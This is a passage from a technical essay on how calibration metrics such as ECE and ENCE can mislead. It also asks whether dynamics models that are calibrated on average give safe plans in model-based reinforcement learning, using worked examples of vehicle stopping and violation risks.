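Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted mean. If the model states a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for the gap to the van and the actual value is 1.0, that bin contributes an error of 100 per cent. If the model states 2.0, the bin contributes 50 per cent. The formula divides by the stated spread, so overconfidence can raise ENCE without limit, while underconfidence contributes at most 100 per cent per bin.

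ENCE detects random widths like those in the Cauchy example. But, as Levi and colleagues acknowledge, a model that states the same standard deviation everywhere gets an ENCE of zero if that number matches its overall error. In the earlier example of noisy and quiet states, with true standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 metres, a constant 0.71 metres gets a perfect score but is overconfident in the noisy states. Levi and colleagues suggest reporting, alongside ENCE, how much the stated standard deviations vary. In *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, Pernot (2023) calls calibration given the stated uncertainty "consistency" and calibration given the input features "adaptivity". ENCE tests consistency but not adaptivity.

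### Why a calibrated model gets a positive score

A measured ECE adds up the absolute gaps in its bins, so chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives every step a 1 per cent risk of violation. Because all the predictions are tied, the tester splits 1,000 steps at random into ten bins of 100. Each bin contains one violation on average, but the count $X$ varies, and the bin's gap is $|X-1|/100$.

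The expected gap is easy to work out. Since $X$ averages 1, its excesses above 1 and its shortfalls below 1 must balance. A shortfall happens only when $X = 0$, and its size is then 1. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}|X-1| = 2\,P(X=0) = 2 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.73,$$

and the expected measured ECE is about 0.0073. The true value is zero. The error is nearly three-quarters of the probability that the model is trying to predict.

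For events that are less rare, a normal approximation gives a general formula. Pernot derives it for the mean absolute value of binned averages. The average residual in a bin of $n/K$ cases has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)K/n}$, and the absolute value of a centred normal variable averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ of its standard deviation, so a calibrated forecaster has

$$\mathbb{E}\,\widehat{\text{ECE}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,K}{\pi n}}.$$

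In the example this gives 0.0079, close to the exact figure. Quadrupling the number of bins doubles the bias, and halving it again requires four times as much data.

The binned squared error is also positive on average under perfect calibration, because its expected value includes a variance term as well as each bin's squared gap. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives the exact expression. When the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance term is about $K/6n$ for $K$ bins and $n$ cases. With 15 bins and 1,000 cases, it is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05.

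The bias largely disappears when a model is badly calibrated, because noise then seldom changes the sign of a gap. If the forecaster still states 1 per cent but the real risk is 5 per cent, the expected measured ECE is 0.0401, against a true value of 0.04. A perfect recalibration, which changes the stated risk to 5 per cent, reduces the true ECE to zero but the expected measured ECE only to 0.017. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) also shows, using simulated models, that the bias grows as calibration improves, which makes measured improvements unreliable.

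### Why a miscalibrated model can score zero

Averaging within a bin can instead lower the measured ECE, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose one bin holds equal numbers of two kinds of step. Behind parked vans, the model predicts a violation risk of 0.2, and the true frequency is 0.4. On bends, it predicts 0.4, and the true frequency is 0.2. The mean predicted risk and the mean frequency are both 0.3, so the bin's gap is zero, although the true ECE is 0.2. A planner that accepted predicted risks up to 0.3 would permit the more dangerous actions behind vans and reject the safer ones on bends.

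Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one model on the interval from 0 to 1, they construct a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

They also found signs of this in practice. On 25,000 ImageNet photographs, a recalibrated image classifier had a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with narrower bins. They attribute the rise to errors that had cancelled out in the wide bins, though some of it could be the noise described above, which also increases with the number of bins.

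The two biases do not reliably offset each other. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) separate them in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* and conclude that the expected measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ECE. A reported ECE of 0.02 could come from a perfectly calibrated model with few test cases or from a poorly calibrated model with wide bins.

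### Choosing the bins

Researchers commonly use 15 bins of equal width, which work poorly for violation risks because nearly all of these risks are small. With ten equal-width bins, steps with stated risks of 0.1 per cent and 9 per cent fall into the same bin, along with almost every other step the vehicle takes. Equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of cases, separate the low risks from each other. But if only 1 per cent of steps have a high stated risk, the top bin of ten will contain those steps and nine times as many lower-risk ones.

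Roelofs and colleagues compared the two schemes by what they call bias by construction. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted smooth curves to the distribution of stated confidences and to the relation between confidence and accuracy. They then simulated test sets from these curves. Because the curves determined the true calibration error, they could compute each estimator's bias. Equal-mass bins had the smaller bias throughout, especially on datasets where the stated confidences clustered near one end of the range. Violation risks cluster near the other end, so the finding probably carries over to them, though the study did not test rare events.

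Their simulations also show that the bias can change which recalibration method looks best. They compared three methods on each of the ten classifiers. The method with the lowest error under the usual binned ECE was also the one with the lowest true error, by their best estimate, for three of the ten.

How many bins to use depends on the amount of data. For equal-width bins, and a true frequency that changes by at most $L$ times any change in the stated probability, Futami and Fujisawa bound the expected total error by

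$$\frac{1+L}{K} + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The first term comes from cancellation within bins and the second from noise. The bound is smallest when $K$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$. It then shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the data. The guarantee is weak, since with $L = 1$ and 1,000 cases, the bound is still 0.27 at the best choice of about 23 bins.

Pernot found that ENCE depends on bins in the same way. For a calibrated model with normal errors, the root-mean-square error of a bin of $n/K$ cases fluctuates by a fraction of about $\sqrt{K/2n}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ as before gives an expected ENCE of about $\sqrt{K/\pi n}$. With 5,000 cases and 36 bins this is 4.8 per cent, which agrees with the 5 per cent Pernot obtained by simulation. With 144 bins, the expected ENCE of the same calibrated model would be nearly 10 per cent.

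The number of bins hardly affects ENCE when a model is badly calibrated. On one set of predictions for materials, ENCE was around 30 per cent over a wide range of bin numbers. The number matters for well-calibrated models, because their ENCE is mostly noise. To remove the noise, Pernot computes ENCE for several numbers of bins $K$, plots it against $\sqrt K$ and extends the straight line back to zero bins. The intercept estimates the calibration error without the noise, and should be compatible with zero for a calibrated model. For a set of 13,885 molecular energies, earlier researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5 per cent with 15 bins and considered it low. Pernot's intercept was 1.9 per cent, which is smaller but clearly above zero.

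A follow-up, *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023), adds that bins should hold at least 30 cases and that results with very few bins often depart from the line. A single enormous error can also dominate its bin. Many testers fix the number of bins. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which compares methods on optical pulse recordings, uses 15 for every method. This makes the comparison fairer but does not show how much of any score is noise.

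### Estimators that correct for the bins

The noise in a squared gap has a known average, so a tester can subtract it. Roelofs and colleagues credit this idea to two papers on weather forecasting from 2012, one by Bröcker and one by Ferro and Fricker. A version that Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, use can be written for a yes-or-no event as

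$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{n}\left((\bar y_k - \bar f_k)^2 - \frac{s_k^2}{|B_k|}\right),$$

where $s_k^2$ is the sample variance of the residuals $y_i - f(x_i)$ in bin $k$, and the sum skips bins with fewer than two cases. For a calibrated model $T$ averages zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases this kind of estimator needs grows with $\sqrt K$, whereas the uncorrected one needs a number that grows with $K$. *T-Cal* (2022), which builds a formal test of calibration on a debiased estimator, gives an example in which the uncorrected version fails to register the miscalibration.

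The correction works on average, but the result of a single test of a rare event can still be misleading. In the example with a 1 per cent risk and ten bins of 100 steps, $T$ has a standard deviation of about 0.000045. If $T$ is one standard deviation above zero for a calibrated model, the reported error is its square root, 0.0067, which is only slightly lower than the uncorrected method's 0.0073. The subtraction also doesn't stop errors from cancelling within a bin. In the bin that mixes vans and bends, the debiased estimate is zero on average, like the plain one.

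A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, and Sun and colleagues construct one for the squared error. The random error in $T$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for a miscalibrated model and faster for a calibrated one. Their interval allows for both cases, and includes zero only when $T$ is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. Error bars usually come from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test cases, but Sun and colleagues report that its intervals contain the true value too rarely, particularly for models with small calibration errors.

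Their guarantee holds for large samples and rests on two assumptions. The true frequency must vary smoothly with the stated probability, and the number of cases in even the emptiest bin must grow as the sample grows. The second assumption is hard to meet for violation risks. If one step in 10,000 has a stated risk above 0.5, a test set of 10,000 steps has on average one case across all the bins above 0.5.

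Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different correction. Their "monotonic sweep" increases the number of equal-mass bins until the observed frequencies stop rising from bin to bin, and uses the last number for which they did rise. In their simulations of realistic classifiers it had less bias than the debiased estimator, while the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. It also agreed with the best estimate of the true error on the choice of recalibration method in seven cases out of ten, compared with three for the usual ECE. Even so, detecting a miscalibration of 2 per cent took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10 per cent were reliably detectable. (These figures are for forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the noise is much larger than for rare events.)

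The sweep assumes that events given a higher probability happen more often. Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption for models trained by maximum likelihood and tested on data like their training data. It fails for the vans and bends, where two bins would have frequencies of 0.4 and then 0.2, so the sweep stops at a single bin and gives an error of zero. I don't think that example is typical, but a model that has seen few dangerous states may well rank them wrongly.

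Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, do without bins and accept an error in a known direction. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Split the test cases into five parts.
2. On four of them, fit a recalibration function $\hat g$ that predicts the true frequency from the stated probability.
3. For each case in the fifth part, record $y - f$ if $\hat g(f)$ is above $f$, and $f - y$ if it is below.
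4. Repeat for the other parts and average all the recorded values.

Where the true frequency is $C$, a case contributes $|C - f|$ on average if $\hat g$ lies on the correct side of $f$, and $-|C-f|$ if it lies on the wrong side. The expected result therefore cannot exceed the true ECE. Chance patterns cannot inflate it either, because $\hat g$ has never seen the cases that it is applied to. In the language of scoring rules, the estimate is a held-out excess risk: the penalty that the model could have avoided by recalibrating. (The same device can measure coverage state by state if the fitted function also receives the state.)

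For the calibrated forecaster of a 1 per cent event, the estimator averages exactly zero, or slightly more once Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. It also recovers the full error of 0.2 for the vans and bends, even with a recalibration function that can only increase. Such a function assigns 0.3 to both, which is above 0.2 and below 0.4, so both directions are correct.

Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data, redrawing the outcomes from a fitted model so that the true error was known. The median estimate was 84 per cent of the true ECE but only 37 per cent of the true squared error, which depends on the size of the correction as well as its direction. Variants of the method overestimated the ECE in 13 to 34 per cent of trials, compared with 69 to 98 per cent for most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases. However,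 plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the method in overall accuracy. The method's main advantage for a safety test is knowing which way the estimate errs. A high value is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low value may only mean that $\hat g$ failed to detect it.

The method also splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. When the predicted risk of a violation is below one half, the overconfident part is the error from understating that risk. A planner needs to know this part more than the total error.

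### Why a small ECE says little about rare violations

Better estimators do not help if the true ECE is uninformative. Suppose violations follow 0.1 per cent of steps, and a model always predicts zero risk. Its ECE is 0.001, which would look excellent in any table of results. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes more generally that when most predicted probabilities are tiny, ECE stays small even if the true frequencies are many times larger.

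The gap between two probabilities is never more than their sum, so ECE is at most the average stated risk plus the overall frequency of violations. If both are 0.1 per cent, the true ECE cannot exceed 0.2 per cent.

The table compares four forecasters on 1,000 steps. Ten of the steps are dangerous, with a true violation risk of 10 per cent, and the other 990 are safe. The last column gives the average measured ECE with ten equal-mass bins.

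| Stated risk of violation | True ECE | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in dangerous states, 0 elsewhere (correct) | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 20% in dangerous states, 0 elsewhere | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1% everywhere | 0 | 0.0018 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The forecaster that identifies every dangerous state but predicts twice the actual risk has the same true ECE as the one that always predicts zero, and a slightly worse measured ECE. The forecaster that always predicts 0.1 per cent is the climatological forecaster from the previous section. Its true ECE is zero, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes of such forecasters, but its measured ECE is the worst of the four. With ten equal-mass bins, it would need about 7,000 steps to score better than the forecaster that always predicts zero.

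An alternative is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) considers it particularly important in high-risk applications. It avoids averaging a bad bin with good ones, but it picks out the noisiest bin. Even for the calibrated forecaster of a 1 per cent event, with ten bins of 100 steps, the largest gap averages about 0.018, nearly twice the event's probability. The measure also reveals errors in dangerous states only if those states make up most of their bin.

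All these measures also depend on the test containing violations. In more than a third of tests like the one in the table, the 1,000 steps contain no violations, and the forecaster that always predicts zero then has a measured ECE of exactly zero.

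## Does a dynamics model that is calibrated on average lead to better or safer plans?

Much of the evidence for using calibrated dynamics models comes from three sets of experiments in which Malik and colleagues compared agents with and without recalibrated models. Recalibration usually raised the reward. None of the experiments counted constraint violations, so they are stronger evidence that recalibration improves plans than that it makes them safer.

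### Recalibration and reward

In one experiment by Malik and colleagues, an agent ordered perishable goods for a shop. The penalty was the number of units that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but could not buy. The sales data covered the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. They trained a neural network on data from January 2014 to May 2016 to predict demand over the next five days, and tested the planner on the following three months. At each decision the planner sampled 5,000 random order sequences, estimated the expected reward of each with 300 samples from the model, and placed the first order of the best sequence. The table gives averages over ten trials and includes, for comparison, a simple rule that always stocks 1.5 times the expected demand.

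| | Recalibrated model | Original model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped to the shop | 332,150 | 319,692 | 338,011 |
| Units wasted | 7,466 (2.2%) | 3,148 (1.0%) | 13,699 (4.1%) |
| Units out of stock | 9,327 (2.8%) | 17,358 (5.4%) | 11,817 (3.5%) |
| Total penalty | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

The paper's text puts the improvement from recalibration at 14 per cent, but the figures in its table give 18 per cent.

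The total fell because stockouts nearly halved, even though waste more than doubled. That is a good trade if both count equally. In a constrained problem they would not, because one of them would be the cost, with its own limit. The original model would have met a 2 per cent limit on waste but broken a 3 per cent limit on stockouts, and the recalibrated model would have done the reverse.

The second set of experiments used contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of a case, picks one of several options and learns the reward of that option only. The algorithm, LinUCB, models reward as a linear function of the description and picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. On two synthetic datasets with linear rewards, recalibration made almost no difference (1,209.8 against 1,210.3 on one of them). On four real datasets it raised the total reward. The largest gain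 was on census data, from 208 to 604. The smallest relative gain was on a dataset of mushrooms, from 1,429 to 1,676, and is doubtful because the reported uncertainty is about 160 on each figure. Even on the census data, the recalibrated agent earned only about half of the achievable 1,200, because a linear model still fit the rewards poorly.

In the third set of experiments, Malik and colleagues used simulated robots. They started with an existing agent that plans with an ensemble (several neural networks trained on the same task). They added a recalibration layer for each component of the state and refitted these layers after every trial. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, which they report is half the data the previous leading method needed. On two other tasks, it did at least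 as well as the original agent.

These curves show the highest reward obtained so far, averaged over ten runs, so they can never fall and would not show a trial in which the robot crashed. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of calibration. In a cart-pole task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the recalibrated model was more accurate in early trials, and its intervals were narrower as well as better calibrated. Because the agent collects its own training data, any early advantage also improves its later models.

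Malik and colleagues argue, as in the parked-van example, that an agent with overconfident intervals will enter failure states more often than it predicts, but they did not test this safety claim.

### Later tests, and why reward is a weak guide to safety

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) comes closer to testing safety. It compares predictors of pedestrians' paths inside a planner whose safety constraints depend on the predicted uncertainty. On scenes from real-world datasets, the planner succeeded more often when the predictors' confidence levels were close to the observed frequencies. In one scene, the better-calibrated predictor had larger confidence regions, and the planner took a longer route that reached the goal without a collision. But modest improvements in calibration brought no noticeable benefit. The better-calibrated predictors were also trained with a different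 loss, which can change more than their calibration.

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compares four learned models, all well calibrated, and finds their planning rewards statistically equivalent, even though the mean squared errors differed by a factor of eight in one comparison. Training one of the models on 400 episodes instead of 25 cut its squared error by more than two thirds but did not change the reward. Because all four models were calibrated, the experiment cannot show how miscalibration would have affected the reward.

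One explanation is that a planner that only maximises reward just has to pick the best action, which it can do even with an inaccurate model. Malik and colleagues concede that an uncalibrated model may work well if it ranks the actions correctly. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) likewise finds that planning gains track a decision-based measure more closely than they track prediction error.

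To enforce a safety limit, a planner needs accurate risk estimates as well as a correct ranking of actions. If a model predicts half the true risk of every action, it still ranks them correctly, but a planner with a 5 per cent limit will permit actions with a true risk of up to 10 per cent. Calibration could therefore matter more for constraints than experiments on reward suggest. But the predictions have to be calibrated for the particular action the planner is considering, and calibration on average does not guarantee this.

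### What the theorem proves

Malik and colleagues support their experiments with a proof that, in environments with finitely many states, a policy has the same value under the true dynamics $T$ as under any calibrated model $\hat T$. Calibrated here means that the agent moves to state $s'$ on a fraction $p$ of the steps where the model gives that move probability $p$. The steps are drawn from the policy's stationary distribution $\sigma$, which gives the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state, and the value is also an average over $\sigma$.

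Their printed proof uses the model for only one step, and then values the next state with the true value function instead of the model's own. The theorem is still correct, and the missing steps show how little it requires:

1. Calibration makes the average predicted probability of each next state equal to its actual frequency:
$$\sum_{s,a}\sigma(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat T(s'\mid s,a) = P(S'=s').$$
2. Because $\sigma$ is stationary under the true dynamics, the frequency on the right is $\sigma(s')$.
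3. So $\sigma$ is stationary under the model too. If a simulated run starts from $\sigma$, its state has the distribution $\sigma$ at every later step.
4. The expected reward per step is then the same in the model as in reality, and both give the policy an average value of $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[R]/(1-\gamma)$.

The result depends only on the equation in step 1, which is marginal calibration in Gneiting's sense. This equation holds even for a model that predicts $\sigma$ as the next-state distribution for every state and action. Such a model is the climatological forecaster again, and it gives exactly the right average value for the policy even though it cannot distinguish one action from another.

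For continuous quantities, uniform PIT values do not guarantee even the equation in step 1. Gneiting and colleagues constructed an artificial forecaster that mixes the true distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted up or down at random by one standard deviation. Its PIT values are exactly uniform. When the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 around a mean drawn from a standard normal distribution, it exceeds 3 in 1.7 per cent of cases, but the forecaster gives that event an average probability of 2.9 per cent. The theorem therefore does not cover the recalibration that Malik and colleagues applied to their robots, because that method works on quantiles.

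The theorem also concerns a different average from the one a safety constraint limits. In their constrained problem, Wendl and colleagues calculate expected cost from the states where episodes begin, such as a vehicle at rest, which can be quite unlike the states where the policy spends its time.

### Two actions with the same stated risk

The gap between a policy's average value and the value of one action is easiest to see with two actions. In some ordinary state, a risky action leads to an unsafe state 23 per cent of the time and a careful action does so 3 per cent of the time. The policy takes the risky action on 10 per cent of steps, so the overall frequency is

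$$0.1 \times 0.23 + 0.9 \times 0.03 = 0.05.$$

A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk for both actions is perfectly calibrated on this policy's data, so its true expected calibration error is zero and recalibration would leave it unchanged. A planner with a 5 per cent risk limit would permit both actions, although the true risk of one is more than four times the limit.

Suppose each visit to the unsafe state has a cost of 1, the agent then returns to the ordinary state, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the expected total cost from the ordinary state.

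| Plan | True cost | Cost under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the present policy | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Careful action now, then the present policy | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Risky action now, then the present policy | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Risky action every time | 1.71 | 0.43 |

The first row is correct, as the theorem requires. If the risky action earns more reward and the cost budget is 0.5, the planner will choose the last row, and its cost will be about four times what the model predicts. The 5 per cent figure was right only for the old mixture of actions, which the planner no longer uses.

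The model's error only slightly affects its score under a scoring rule. The mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome is 0.0475 for this model and 0.0439 for a model that predicts both risks correctly. Separating the steps by action makes the error obvious, because 100 risky steps would contain about 23 visits to the unsafe state, but the model predicts 5.

The same arithmetic applies if the two risks belong to two kinds of state rather than two actions. The model then gives the wrong value for individual states, even though its average over all states is right.

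### What "calibrated" means in safety proofs

The safety proof for SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, assumes a much stronger kind of calibration, which comes from earlier work on exploration. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, write the next state as $f(s,a)$ plus random noise. After episode $t$ the model has an estimate $\mu_t(s,a)$ of $f(s,a)$, and a spread $\sigma_t(s,a)$ that reflects lack of data. (This $\sigma_t$ is unrelated to the stationary distribution above.) The model is calibrated if there are multipliers $\beta_t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

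$$|f(s,a)-\mu_t(s,a)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s, a \text{ and } t \text{ at once},$$

in every component of the state. The small probability $\delta$ covers the chance that the whole condition fails. It does not allow a small fraction of states to be exceptions.

H-UCRL, the algorithm of Curi and colleagues, explores optimistically, planning as if it could choose any outcome inside the band $\mu_t \pm \beta_t\sigma_t$ at each step. If the band contains the true dynamics, the optimistic plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the best policy's actual reward, so any shortfall from that prediction must come from the width of the band, which shrinks as data arrive. Curi and colleagues use this to bound the regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. If the true dynamics lie outside the band in some state, the algorithm may underestimate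 the best policy's reward and never try that policy.

In safe exploration, the same failure can cause damage. Wendl and colleagues use the condition in their safety theorem to show that their pessimistic cost estimate is never below the true cost. If the band is too narrow in one state, the estimate can be too low there and in every earlier state from which the agent might reach it. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) assumes the condition in a setting where other agents act as adversaries, such as drivers who refuse to let a vehicle merge. Its bound on constraint violations depends on this assumption.

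Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, require a model that, for every state and action, predicts a region containing the true next state. They then look for a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes all unsafe states, and from which no predicted region extends outside the set. An agent that starts in the set therefore stays in it at every step. If the true next state lies outside the predicted region at even one visited state, the agent can leave the set.

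### Why recalibration does not establish the condition

Several of these papers present recalibration as the remedy for miscalibrated neural networks. Curi and colleagues write that networks are not generally calibrated but can be recalibrated to satisfy their assumption, although they describe no recalibration step in their experiments. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also cite Malik and colleagues for recalibration, and Ganguly and colleagues say that one-step predictions can be recalibrated. But recalibration matches predicted frequencies to observed ones over a pool of cases, which falls short of the condition in three ways.

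First, coverage pooled over all states can hide large errors in a few of them. Suppose the model's error is below $2\sigma_t$ on 99 per cent of the steps and equals $10\sigma_t$ on the rest. A band with $\beta_t=2$ has 99 per cent coverage, so recalibrating to a 99 per cent target changes nothing, even though the condition is false. Ganguly and colleagues define violations so that a safe episode cannot cancel an unsafe one, but recalibration allows small errors in some states to cancel large errors in others.

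Secondly, comparing predictions with outcomes tests the total spread, while the condition concerns only the part due to lack of data. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the errors in $\mu_t$ vary from state to state with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If both are normal and independent, the total standard deviation is 0.5 metres. A model that attributes all 0.5 metres to noise and none to lack of data has uniform PIT values. But its $\sigma_t$ is zero, so no multiplier makes the band wide enough.

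Third, the pool contains no data from states the agent has never visited. In Curi and colleagues' experiments, the HalfCheetah task has 17 state variables and 6 action variables. Even with only two values for each variable, there would be about 8.4 million combinations, but their agent took 250,000 steps.

The condition only requires the band to be wide enough, so a very large $\beta_t$ makes it easier to satisfy. A model with extremely wide bands can meet it and still fail every test of average calibration. But a larger $\beta_t$ also weakens the guarantee or makes the agent more cautious. The regret bound for H-UCRL contains $\beta$ raised to the power of the episode length, so doubling $\beta$ multiplies the bound by about a thousand for an episode of ten steps. In the method of Wendl and colleagues, doubling $\beta$ doubles the penalty for uncertainty, and the agent switches to its fallback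 policy sooner.

The condition has been proved for Gaussian processes, which infer a smooth function from data and estimate their uncertainty about it. The proof requires the true dynamics to have a bounded norm, a measure of complexity, in the family of functions that the model assumes. Wendl and colleagues assume that this bound is known. The guarantee therefore depends on prior knowledge of how complex the true dynamics can be, which a coverage test cannot provide.

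Luo and Ma call it a challenging open question how to obtain a model that is calibrated in their sense. They use the mean predictions of an ensemble as a coarse substitute for the region that should contain the next state. These few points will almost never include the exact next state, so their experiments do not meet the assumption of their own argument. Their agent still had no safety violations in four runs of each of four tasks, while the other methods they tested had many. When they replaced the learned certificate with a hand-designed one, violations were frequent, so the dynamics model alone did not account for the safe behaviour. The tasks had only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma found that in larger state spaces it became harder to learn an accurate and calibrated model, even on the training distribution.

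Gaussian process models can also be miscalibrated in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) attributes temporary safety violations early in training to imperfect calibration.

Even a miscalibrated uncertainty estimate can help steer an agent away from doubtful predictions if it rises where the model's error rises. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several measures of uncertainty with the true error of a dynamics model. In a simulated run of a hopping robot, the variance across an ensemble followed the error most closely. However, this correlation doesn't bound the error. An uncertainty estimate that is always one tenth of the error correlates with it perfectly, but a band of three times that estimate on either side of the prediction would never contain the true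 value.

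## How can a predictor be right on average and wrong in the dangerous states?

Coverage over a whole test set is a weighted average. If the states fall into groups $g$, and $I(X)$ is the interval that the model predicts in state $X$, then

$$P\big(Y \in I(X)\big) = \sum_g P(X \in g)\; P\big(Y \in I(X) \mid X \in g\big).$$

Average coverage weights each group of states by how often it occurs, so an average of 90 per cent mostly reflects coverage in common states and depends very little on rare ones. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the cases, the model could miss every outcome in it and still reach 90 per cent by covering 91.8 per cent of the rest. The same applies to a single quantile. If 5 per cent of all costs exceed their stated 0.95-quantile, the rate within a group of weight $w$ can be as high as $0.05/w$. That is 10 per cent for a group containing half the cases, and in a group of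 5 per cent or less, every cost could exceed its stated quantile.

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 16 metres per second has to stop at a chosen point behind a van. A model predicts the overshoot, the distance in metres by which the vehicle passes that point (negative if it stops short). The planner brakes earlier on slippery roads, so the mean overshoot is zero on every surface. On each surface the overshoot is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre on dry roads, where 98 per cent of stops happen, and 4 metres on slippery roads, where the other 2 per cent happen. Whatever the surface, the model predicts the pooled distribution of all overshoots. Its PIT values are exactly uniform across all stops, and its 90 per cent interval always runs from −1.70 to 1.70 metres.

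| Road | Share of stops | Coverage of ±1.70 m | Overshoot above 1.70 m | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 98% | 91.2% | 4.4% | 1.64 m |
| Slippery | 2% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 6.58 m |
| All stops | 100% | 90.0% | 5.0% | |

A planner that allows a 5 per cent chance of hitting the van will aim to stop 1.70 metres short of it, but on a slippery road it will hit the van in a third of its stops.

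The vehicle hits the van in 5 per cent of all stops, exactly as the planner allowed, so the model is good enough if the limit applies to the total number of collisions on a fixed mixture of roads. But the total depends on the mixture. If a fifth of the stops were on slippery roads, the same margin would give a collision rate of about 10 per cent. Collisions are also more severe on slippery roads, where the vehicle would on average have travelled another 2.6 metres after reaching the van, compared with 0.4 metres on dry ones.

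The CRPS, a strictly proper scoring rule, penalises the model only slightly. The model's expected score is 0.607 metres, against 0.598 for one that predicts the right spread on each surface. A tester could easily attribute this 1.5 per cent difference to chance.

### Dangerous states carry little weight

An error in a rare group barely moves the average, even when no other error offsets it. A second model predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre on every road, which is exactly right on dry roads. On slippery roads, its 90 per cent intervals cover 31.9 per cent of outcomes, but its average coverage across all roads is 88.8 per cent. With 1,000 independent test stops, the shortfall from 90 per cent is 1.2 standard errors, so the model would pass most tests of average coverage. About 2,700 stops would be needed to bring the shortfall to two standard errors.

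Sorting the same 1,000 stops by road surface gives ample evidence of the failure. About 20 of them are on slippery roads, and 13 or 14 of those outcomes fall outside their intervals, whereas a calibrated model would miss 2. Pooling hides the failure by mixing these 20 stops with 980 that provide no information about it.

### Errors in opposite directions cancel

Errors in dangerous states barely change the average when those states have little weight in it, and errors in opposite directions can cancel completely. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) give a simple example of cancellation in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*. Outcomes always fall below the predicted median for one half of a population and always above it for the other half, so the median is correct on average even though it is wrong for everyone.

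Errors can also cancel at every level at once. They do so for the forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues, mentioned above, that mixes the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random by one standard deviation. Gneiting and colleagues call it the "unfocused forecaster". Let the outcome be normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and write $e = Y - \mu$ for its deviation from the mean and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function. The two possible forecasts for $e$ are

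$$F_+(e) = \tfrac12\big(\Phi(e) + \Phi(e-1)\big), \qquad F_-(e) = \tfrac12\big(\Phi(e) + \Phi(e+1)\big).$$

The cancellation takes three steps.

1. Let $a$ be the $p$-quantile of $F_+$, so that $\tfrac12(\Phi(a) + \Phi(a-1)) = p$.
2. Then $F_-(a-1) = \tfrac12(\Phi(a-1) + \Phi(a)) = p$ as well, so the $p$-quantile of $F_-$ is $a-1$.
3. The outcome falls at or below the stated quantile with probability $\Phi(a)$ after an upward shift and $\Phi(a-1)$ after a downward one. The average of the two is $p$.

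At $p = 0.95$, $a$ is about 2.34. Outcomes exceed the stated quantile 1.0 per cent of the time after an upward shift and 9.0 per cent of the time after a downward one, for an average of 5 per cent.

A real model's errors can vary with the state in the same way that the coin-tossing model's errors vary with the coin. If a cost model shifts its predictions up on open roads and down in traffic, and each makes up half of the driving, its PIT values are exactly uniform overall, but the actual risk in traffic is nearly twice the predicted risk.

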